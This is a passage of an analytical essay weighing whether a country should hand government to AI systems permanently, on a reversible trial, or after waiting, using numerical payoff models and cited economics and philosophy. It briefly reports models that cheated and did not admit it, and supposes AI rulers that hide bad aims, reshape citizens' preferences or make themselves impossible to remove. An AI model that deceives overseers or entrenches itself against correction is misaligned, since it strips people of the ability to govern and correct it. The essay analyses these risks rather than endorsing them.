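If AI rule were bad and people could end it, some might still keep it because they feared the upheaval. Others might think that human ministers would do even worse, and after long enough under AI rule they could be right. The formula assumes that human government is still worth 0 when people return to it. If people were so out of practice at governing that it was worth −30, the trial would be worth about 52 instead of 56.8 with e at 0.42.

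People might also have changed so much that they no longer saw what was wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They searched for exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues think people may approve in the moment of things that are bad for them later, or may sincerely want to defer.

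Some users did come to harm, and whether they regretted it depended on what had happened. In about 50 cases, people had sent messages that the AI wrote for them, often to partners or family. Many regretted it at once, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me". They could compare the message with what they would have said themselves. In another 50 or so cases, users had acted on elaborate conspiracy theories that they had come to believe with the AI's encouragement. Most of them still believed the theories, having lost the standard by which they could have noticed the mistake. A country that had absorbed its AI government's false beliefs would be in the same position, and w would be low.

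Contentment under AI rule would not necessarily be a bad sign, because all societies shape what their members want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western view of individual freedom as a main source of human flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If a woman born under AI rule doesn't miss elections, AI rule has shaped her preferences, just as an earlier society shaped her great-grandmother's attachment to elections. Deferring to AI doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong, either. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowering when someone who has GPS loses the ability to navigate by the stars.

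Contentment is therefore weak evidence either way. Suppose that good AI rule would leave most people content 95% of the time, and that bad AI rule would do so 80% of the time because it shapes what they want. If the parliament finds people content, the chance that AI rule is good rises from 60% only to

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 64%.

If bad AI rule left people content only 20% of the time, widespread contentment would put the chance that AI rule is good at 88%. With the original figures, widespread unhappiness would be more informative than contentment, lowering that chance from 60% to 27%.

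The same influence over what people want makes them less likely to leave. If people end bad AI rule only when they are unhappy with it, then w is 0.2. With q at 0.7, e falls to 0.14, and the trial is worth 45.6.

If a parliament tried to get round this by ending AI rule after one period, however content people were, it would end good AI rule too, and the trial would be worth only 20 + R. Even a one-in-ten chance of ending good AI rule by mistake lowers the trial's value by 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 6. People need to be willing to leave AI rule only when it is bad, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on how they feel about it. Death rates and incomes would help, if people collected the figures themselves, and so would the opinions of foreigners who had never lived under AI rule.

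### An option that fails when people need it

A similar problem came up in a debate about human extinction. Someone who is unsure whether humanity's future will be good or bad might still want to prevent extinction, because it is irreversible, while survival lets people decide later whether humanity should continue. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that people in the worst futures would probably be unable or unwilling to make that decision. If they could reflect carefully, agree on what was wrong and act together to stop it, their world probably wouldn't have become so terrible.

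Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, make the same point about whether to settle space. They think that most of the expected harm in the far future lies in worlds run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people today, so leaving the decision to the future adds little value. They still favour reducing the risk of extinction, but mostly for other reasons.

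The country's example can show how much this matters. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of bad AI rule. One is incompetent and worth −20 a period, and the other is tyrannical and worth −180, so the average is still −100. People would end incompetent AI rule with probability 0.8, because it loses their paperwork and doesn't stop them complaining. They would end tyrannical AI rule with probability 0.04. The average is 0.42, as before, but the right to end the trial now saves only

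0.4 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.04 × 180) = 4.64,

compared with 16.8 when both kinds were equally easy to leave. The trial is worth 44.64 + R, and R has to be more than about 38, instead of 8, for it to beat waiting. A parliament that estimates e by asking how often people would end bad AI rule will therefore overvalue the trial. It should ask how much of the *harm* they would prevent.

The objection is probably weaker here than in the debate about extinction. People would need extraordinary selflessness and agreement to end civilisation for the good of the universe, whereas they would only need to want a better government for themselves, as people often have, to end AI rule. The objection also counts more against the trial than against waiting, because a parliament that waits leaves the decision to people who have not yet lived under AI rule, though they may rely heavily on AI advice.

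### Might the AI systems hand control back?

People may not have to take control if the AI systems give it up. The 2026 forum post that urged societies to maintain their human institutions offers several reasons why they might:

- They conclude that the handoff was a mistake by people's own standards, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or because the danger that prompted it was exaggerated.
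- They finish a limited job, such as getting the world through an emergency, and return control before anyone decides what comes next.
- They can't go further without becoming more capable or working in unfamiliar conditions, and can't make sure that they would still be trustworthy.
- They have bad aims and know it, but are honest enough on this one point to step down. Or they notice bad values spreading among AI systems and hand back control before catching them.

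Even a small chance that the AI systems would hand back control themselves could matter. Suppose they would do so with probability 0.2 whenever people failed to end bad AI rule. The chance that bad AI rule ends would rise from 0.42 to 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.536. With R at 0, the trial would be worth about 61.4, slightly more than waiting.

But most of these reasons assume that the systems have good aims, so handback has the same weakness as the right to reverse. Suppose an incompetent AI government would step down half the time when people hadn't removed it, and a tyrannical one never would. The trial is then worth only 0.4 more than before. Only the last reason covers systems with bad aims, and it requires them to be honest about what they have most reason to hide. There is little sign of such honesty so far. Most of the models that the UK's AI Security Institute caught cheating did not admit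 it when asked.

People also have to accept control when AI systems hand it back. A child king might beg a resigning vizier to stay, and a contented country could vote to give the AI systems their powers back the same week. If its people accepted control but had forgotten how to govern, the result could be a disaster even though the AI systems had behaved admirably.

### Staying in practice

According to the forum post, people would be busy after a handoff, explaining their values to the AI systems and advising them on subjects the systems hadn't mastered, such as philosophy. One commenter objected that this wouldn't keep people able to govern. Reviewing someone else's plan is different from thinking of the options, choosing under pressure and carrying out the decision, and people can judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves. AI systems would also take over the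 hardest decisions first, which are the ones that teach people the most. An official could still sound competent long after losing the ability to do the job. If AI rule went well, nothing would expose the loss, and keeping people in practice would look like a waste of money.

The commenter didn't say what practice would involve, but the experiments suggest some possibilities. Wu and colleagues found that people who did more of their own reasoning while AI help was available gained more skill. Their finding about overestimated ability also suggests that a country should test its officials with the AI switched off. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so the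 hints may not explain the difference. Still, a parliament could reasonably ask an AI system for objections to its bill before asking it for a finished one.

Frequent short breaks from AI might not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish centres alternated between days with and without AI, but their doctors' unaided detection still fell. The Norwegian doctors stopped using it for a long stretch and showed no clear loss. If the difference between the countries is real, a minister who governs without AI for a whole year may keep more of her skill than one who does so one day a week.

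A country could also leave one province under human government throughout. Its officials would stay in practice and could train others, and people elsewhere could compare its death rates and incomes with their own. The province might raise w as well as q, because people born under AI rule could move there for a few years and find out what self-government is like.

All this costs money and gives up some of the benefits of AI rule. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. In the example, with w at 0.6, raising q from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts e from 0.42 to 0.54 and adds 4.8 to the value of the trial. A parliament that has already decided on a trial should pay up to 4.8 for that improvement. One that has no curiosity and could wait for a reliable inquiry instead should prefer the trial only if the practice costs less than 1.6.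 With w at 0.3, the same improvement in q adds only 2.4. If nobody would ever want to go back, the country would be paying for a reserve of skilled officials it would never use.

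## When is keeping the choice open the worse choice?

Keeping the choice open has drawbacks besides the need to keep officials in practice. A parliament that waits may lose the chance to delegate at all, or may allow irreparable harm in the meantime. To see how large these drawbacks must be to make waiting the worse choice, we can leave out discovery by setting R at 0 and return to the choice between delegating irrevocably now, worth 40, and waiting for an inquiry that finds the truth, worth 60.

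Waiting becomes the worse choice if it causes an extra loss of more than 20. The loss must be extra because the 60 already reflects the country going without AI rule in the first period. If AI systems would have run the hospitals better in those years, that benefit is part of the 100, and a parliament that also treated it as a loss from waiting would count it twice. But a war that AI rule would have prevented does add to the loss if it also leaves the country poorer in the second period.

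The opportunity to delegate may also lapse. The company that built the systems might withdraw them, or a frightened public might permanently ban AI rule. If the probability of losing the opportunity is p, waiting is worth 60 × (1 − p), which is less than 40 once p exceeds one third.

| Assumption | Delegate now | Wait and learn | Waiting loses if it costs more than | Or if the chance of a lapse exceeds |
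|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 40 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| The inquiry is right 90% of the time | 40 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| AI rule has a 65% chance of being good | 60 | 65 | 5 | 8% |
| The second period is nine times as long as the first | 200 | 540 | 340 | 63% |

A parliament that is already fairly confident has little room to wait, and one that cares about a long future has a great deal.

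Large losses from waiting are a reason to start AI rule quickly, but they don't by themselves justify making it irrevocable. A trial of AI rule can start just as soon, and it is worth 40 + 40e, where e is still the exercise probability. As long as nobody ends good AI rule by mistake, that is never less than the 40 from irrevocable delegation, so making AI rule permanent must bring some further benefit to be justified.

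### Handing over to AIs that keep reflecting

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks AI could govern better than people in three ways. Developers can train AI systems to be compassionate and honest, whereas nobody shaped human evolution toward those traits. The systems could work out questions too hard for people, such as how to divide resources in space without wasting them on competition. They could also respond quickly enough to threats that leave humans no time to think.

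He wants the AI systems to revise their values as they reflect, instead of preserving ours. Nearly every past society did things that now look monstrous, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. He thinks our own errors may include ignoring the suffering of wild animals and, in future, of digital minds. He compares an AI government that froze today's values to the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society.

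Before people hand over most important decisions, he would look for six things:

- strong evidence that the systems aren't hiding their aims;
- skill at philosophy, including a willingness to hold moral views that people don't hold;
- no wish to lock in whatever they happen to value now;
- preferences stable enough to change only for good reasons, which he thinks current systems lack;
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question, and immense superiority before they take over most of them;
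- a record of good decisions with less at stake, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the big decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

These conditions make his case much less urgent than his conclusion suggests. He says he is arguing mainly about whether a handover should happen, and only secondarily about when. He is willing to wait until people are sure that the AI has no hidden aims, unless the alternative is worse. METR's reviewers couldn't confidently rule out misalignment in the systems of 2026, so his first condition isn't met, and a parliament that accepted his whole argument would still have to vote no this year. He opposes a lasting refusal. He worries that measures to prevent a handover in the short term make it less likely that one ever happens, which in the example means a higher p.

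He also rejects a compromise in which AI systems advise and people keep a veto. He argues that a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make Carlsen play worse. People would ignore the advice they most needed, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. Waiting for human approval would also slow everything down.

The chess example works because everybody knows that Carlsen is trying to win and is very good at it. The parliament doesn't know whether its AI systems are trying to rule well or would be good at it. If it knew that both were true, the chance of good AI rule would be close to 100% and there would be little to debate. A veto is useful when the adviser turns out to be incompetent or dishonest, which is what the parliament is worried about.

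### Which side could correct itself?

People often object that handing power to AI is irreversible, so society should be very sure first. Bentham's Bulldog replies that one could say the same about leaving power with humans. He doesn't see why human power that may later pass to AI is less risky than AI power that may later pass to humans. He also points out that humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

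In the example, waiting means that humans hold power that may later pass to AI, and the trial means that AI holds power that may later pass to humans. So far, we have assumed that people who learn that AI rule would be good always choose it. If they choose it with probability g, waiting is worth 60g, while the trial is still worth 40 + 40e.

| Chance that people would accept good AI rule (g) | Waiting is worth | The trial beats waiting if e is more than |
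|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 36 | any value |

Neither keeping the choice open nor handing control to AI is safer by definition. Which is safer depends on whether people are more likely to accept good AI rule or to escape bad AI rule.

Some of his views suggest that g is high. He thinks it likely that humans will stop making the most important decisions in the long run, because AI will be far superior and competition will favour those who rely on it. If that's right, a country that refuses this year will get the offer again, probably with better systems and under growing pressure to accept. It is hard to think of a comparable pressure to return power to humans. After decades of AI rule, people would have less skill and power than before, and the systems would have more. He could answer that competition will hand power to the wrong AIs, which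 maximise profits and have no moral aims. That is a good reason to decide carefully who gets power, but it doesn't make a human refusal hard to reverse.

A better argument for his side is that people resist some corrections much more than others. They have already made the moral improvements they found easy, so the ones left for AI to suggest are likely to be the ones they hate. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of good AI rule. One is worth 20 a period and runs the country much as people already want. The other is worth 180 because it would put right a great wrong that most people don't recognise. They accept the first kind with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5, so g averages 0.7. Waiting is then worth

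0.6 × (0.5 × 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 180) = 32.4.

If people accepted both kinds equally often, it would be worth 42. The difference makes delegating now the better choice. The right to end AI rule has the same weakness.

But the 180 is hard to defend to a parliament. By assumption, most citizens don't think the wrong is a wrong, so someone has to judge the outcome by a standard those citizens reject. A reformer in a slave-owning country would have had to do that and would have been right, but a fanatic would have to do it too.

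Adelstein's third condition is meant to make this less frightening, because systems that keep revising their values might correct their own mistakes without anyone having to remove them. But this protects people only if the systems meet the condition. Elections, courts and rival countries can correct a ruler who doesn't want to be corrected, and human tyrants eventually die, whereas an AI government might be impossible to correct from outside and might never die.

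For a single country that says "not yet", human government therefore looks easier to correct. Adelstein allows that AI might be harder to remove. If the handover comes early, he would ideally have a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, through which people could take back control. That would make the handover a trial, in the country's terms. His case against refusing forever is much stronger than his case for any step the parliament couldn't reverse.

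### When doing nothing can't be undone

In climate policy, too, both waiting and acting can be hard to reverse. If a government waits for better science before cutting emissions, carbon dioxide builds up that it can't easily remove, but if it acts now, it spends money on power stations and railways that it can't get back if warming turns out to be mild. Economists including Larry Epstein, Charles Kolstad, and Alistair and David Ulph studied how the prospect of learning more should affect such decisions. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2007) revisits the conditions under which that prospect should make a government hold back from an irreversible step.

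Expecting to learn more favours the option that is easier to undo. A government that expects climate science to improve therefore has more reason to act now if the money it spends is easier to recover than the climate, and more reason to wait if it isn't. When both options are irreversible, whether expected learning favours acting or waiting depends on the particular case.

Fisher and Hanemann's study of polluted lakes shows that the prospect of learning more can strengthen the case for acting at once. This happens in what they call a critical period, when a government that fails to act would never find it worth acting later, whatever it learned. For instance, phosphates might kill the trout and a less desirable fish might take their place, so that cleaning the water afterwards wouldn't bring the trout back. The government couldn't use anything it learned after that. If it builds a treatment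 plant instead, it can still stop treating the water if the lake turns out not to matter.

Being physically able to reverse a choice matters only if reversing it could be worthwhile. Someone could turn a lakeshore steel mill into a bowling alley, but that doesn't help if the conversion would never pay. An approaching deadline isn't always critical either. If the damage becomes irreversible only after a delay, the government can use what it learns in the meantime, and Fisher and Hanemann found that this learning could strengthen or weaken the case for acting now.

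Suppose that this year really is the parliament's last chance to accept AI rule. Its options are worth:

- 0 if it refuses;
- 40 if it delegates irrevocably;
- 40 + 40e if it starts a trial.

Learning adds 40e to the value of the trial and nothing to the other two options, so a critical period is a reason to start a reversible trial quickly. The parliament should delegate permanently only if a trial is impossible, because its choice would then be between delegation, worth 40, and refusal, worth 0. The irreversibility of delegation would not count against it in that case, since refusal would be irreversible too.

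A parliament should be suspicious of anyone who says this is its last chance to delegate to AI, particularly if they sell the AI systems.

### How fast should a society adopt AI?

Several economists have modeled this question, though most of their models are about adopting AI in the economy rather than letting it govern. Their conclusions depend heavily on how they assume people learn.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) imagine industries that can switch one by one to a technology that makes output grow faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the industries that switched can't switch back. Nobody knows whether it will come, but each year without it slightly lowers the chance that it ever will. In their numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20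 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%.

The best policy in the example is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption is slower in the second case, according to Acemoglu and Lensman, because a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, while a short delay hardly matters to a society that expects many years of fast growth. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit this result to cases where the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

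They assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn at the same speed however little of the technology they use. They also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before the technology is widespread. That is plausible for disinformation, but much less so for an AI system that would misbehave only once it was in power.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of AI that society has adopted. He compares this with "lab learning", where researchers can discover harm without anyone adopting AI. His comparison shows how the prospect of learning changes what a society should adopt in the first period:

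| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using AI | Adopt more | Adopt less if optimistic, more if pessimistic |
| People learn in the lab | No change | Adopt less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

An optimist is someone who would adopt AI even without learning anything.

The country's figures fit his model. At a 60% chance of good AI rule the parliament is an optimist, and if it can learn only by delegating irrevocably, it should hand over three quarters of the country, as on Attanasi and Montesano's approach. At 48% the parliament is a pessimist and would refuse if it could learn nothing, but with learning it should irrevocably hand over a little under half. That plan is worth about 7. Below roughly 45%, it should refuse altogether. If it could reverse the handover, it should be willing to try AI rule across the whole country at any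 chance above one third. (The January 2024 draft has algebra slips in its printed thresholds, so these figures come directly from the payoffs it assumes.)

Gans's argument is the best economic case for moving early, because laboratory tests miss some effects. They can show that a student learns faster with an AI tutor but may not show what happens to effort once every student has one. However, his case for acceleration is stronger when reversal is possible. Even his pessimist's irrevocable step covers much less than the whole country, because its purpose is to inform a decision about the rest.

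In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people can learn about both by using it and by waiting. A regulator oversees a firm that may know more than the regulator does, and that either gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure. Once the firm has scaled the technology up, it can't scale it back. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result with a speed limit, which caps how far the firm may go in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. It doesn't need to punish a firm for staying below the cap, because that firm is keeping its own option to stop, which benefits society too.

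A country could adopt a rule like this by letting AI systems take over at most one department a year, and fewer if auditors found problems. The rule would be harder to keep than in the model, where the regulator can always enforce its cap. Once AI systems ran half the departments, they might be helping to decide how fast they should take over the rest.

### What if people die waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that critics of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, overlook the harm of waiting for it. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

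He considers only people who are alive today. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everybody at once. Launching now rather than never raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as x is below about 97%.

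That doesn't mean people should launch at 97%, because they may be able to make it safer first. In Bostrom's basic timing model, they should launch when another year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than that year's deaths would cost. His formula gives these results if the risk starts at 50%:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
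| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

It makes sense to wait longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If it achieves almost nothing, there's little point in waiting, and if it progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough. In more elaborate versions of his model, Bostrom adds a preference for the near future, a dislike of gambling with one's life, and safety tests. He expects safety work to go fastest just after very capable systems exist, when researchers can study them directly. He therefore tends to favour building such systems quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

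His argument matters for the parliament because the opportunity lapses for anyone who dies during the first period. At Bostrom's death rate, a third of the people alive today would be dead in about 16 years. If any kind of AI rule would keep them alive, and the parliament cared only about them, an inquiry longer than 16 years would be worse than delegating at once.

Much depends on counting only people already born. If the parliament also counts people not yet born, the second period becomes very long and waiting looks much better. Bostrom cites his 2003 work, in which even very long delays could be best on this wider view if they made extinction less likely. Replying to a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't endorse the narrower view all things considered, but thought its implications worth working out. This did not reassure the mathematician Olle Häggström.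 In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Even for people who accept the narrower view, the benefit comes mostly from medicine. A country could use superintelligence to cure its sick without letting it adopt laws, and could let it adopt laws without making that permanent. Someone who is 80 and ill therefore has an excellent reason to want the cures soon, but this gives them no obvious reason to support abolishing parliament.

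Bostrom also explains how waiting could become permanent by accident, even if nobody is weak-willed. If a society's leaders are always healthy and middle-aged, each generation of them may prefer to wait another few decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this in an ordinary race between developers, where a pause by the leader ends when somebody catches up. But under a strictly enforced worldwide ban, no one would be left to catch up, and the people who enforced it might become very powerful. Adelstein's claim that human control can be just as hard to reverse is most convincing here, because a worldwide ban, unlike one parliament's refusal, might not leave other countries free to experiment.

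### Tying oneself to the mast

None of these arguments gives a reason to want permanence for its own sake. Two other reasons are better candidates. The first is that people might use the right to take control back when they shouldn't. The mast that Forethought mentioned comes from Homer's story of Odysseus. The Sirens' song lured sailors to their deaths, but Odysseus wanted to hear it, so he had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot.

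A good AI government might raise taxes to pay for something that wouldn't help anyone for 30 years, and voters might throw it out in the second year. Let m be the chance that people end good AI rule by mistake. The trial is then worth

40 + 40e − 60m.

Irrevocable delegation is worth 40, so it is the better choice when m, the chance of a mistake, is more than two thirds of e. If e is 0.42, m must be above 28%. People would then have to be nearly as likely to throw out good AI rule as bad. That is a pessimistic view of voters but not an absurd one, and it is more plausible if AI rule shapes what people want. If e is only 0.14, a 10% chance of a mistake is enough to make irrevocable delegation better.

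Permanence isn't the only protection against a hasty vote, however. Many constitutions require more than one vote, or a large majority, to change something important. Suppose e is 0.42 and m is 0.3. A trial that a single vote can end is worth 38.8, slightly less than permanence. Now suppose the law requires a second vote two years later, and that this stops half of the mistaken attempts to end AI rule but only a tenth of the justified ones. The trial is then worth

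40 + 40 × 0.378 − 60 × 0.15 = 46.12.

An exit that takes two years is better than an easy exit or no exit. It would do worse if a bad ruling AI used those two years to make itself impossible to remove, so the delay shouldn't be longer than people need to change their minds.

Odysseus had himself tied to the mast only until his ship was past the Sirens' island. His crew, who had wax in their ears and couldn't hear the song, then untied him. A country that followed his example would bind itself for a dangerous period and give the power to release it to someone the danger couldn't affect. If AI systems ran everything, it is hard to say who that would be.

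The same reasoning can also favour legal limits on human governments. If a parliament expects its successor to delegate whatever the inquiry finds, waiting is worth only 20. A hard-to-repeal law that allowed delegation only after a favourable verdict would raise that value back to 60. The fear that later governments will be weak supports rules about how to change course. It supports permanent AI rule only when people's later judgment is almost worthless and no such rule can improve it.

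### Promises between rivals

The second candidate is that a promise may be worth more if nobody can break it. Two rival states might both prefer peace to an arms race, yet each might keep building weapons because it doubts the other will still want peace after its next election. Kokotajlo hopes AI enforcement could remove this doubt. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* adds that weapons keep getting more destructive, so leaving them in human hands for a few hundred more years would probably end in catastrophe.

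Suppose that a treaty neither side can leave is worth 50 to the country, and one that either side can leave is worth 20, because both sides keep some weapons in case the other leaves. If the country needs irrevocable AI rule to get the stronger treaty, that plan is worth 40 + 50 = 90. The trial comes with the weaker treaty and is worth

40 + 40e + 20 = 60 + 40e.

Permanence is better unless e is above 0.75. Here the country is offering a commitment it can't reverse, and no faster or more careful trial can replace that.

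But a treaty about weapons doesn't require permanent AI control over schools and pensions. If the two states could irrevocably hand over only the enforcement of the treaty and keep the rest of AI rule on a trial basis, the country would get 50 + 40 + 40e, which is 106.8 when e is 0.42. It may not be possible to keep the two apart, however. Systems that could stop two great powers from cheating would probably be strong enough to take over schools and pensions as well, so the states would have to trust them with everything even if they had formally handed over only enforcement. Each state would also have to be sure that the other hadn't secretly trained the systems to favour its own side, and current tests can't provide that assurance.

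The states may not need AI to make them keep a promise. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's view that an American and Chinese agreement not to build superintelligence is more plausible than people assume. If progress is gradual, he expects the danger to become visible as systems improve, and both governments would then have their own reasons to keep to a deal. If he's right, an escapable treaty might be worth 40 instead of 20, and the trial would beat full permanence once e was above 0.25.

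Kokotajlo also imagines a more urgent case, where a race to superintelligence is about to turn into a world war and the best remaining bet is to let AI systems run diplomacy and military strategy. That would justify handing over control quickly, perhaps before anyone had finished testing the systems. It would justify making the handover permanent only if the other side refused to stand down as long as either side could take control back.
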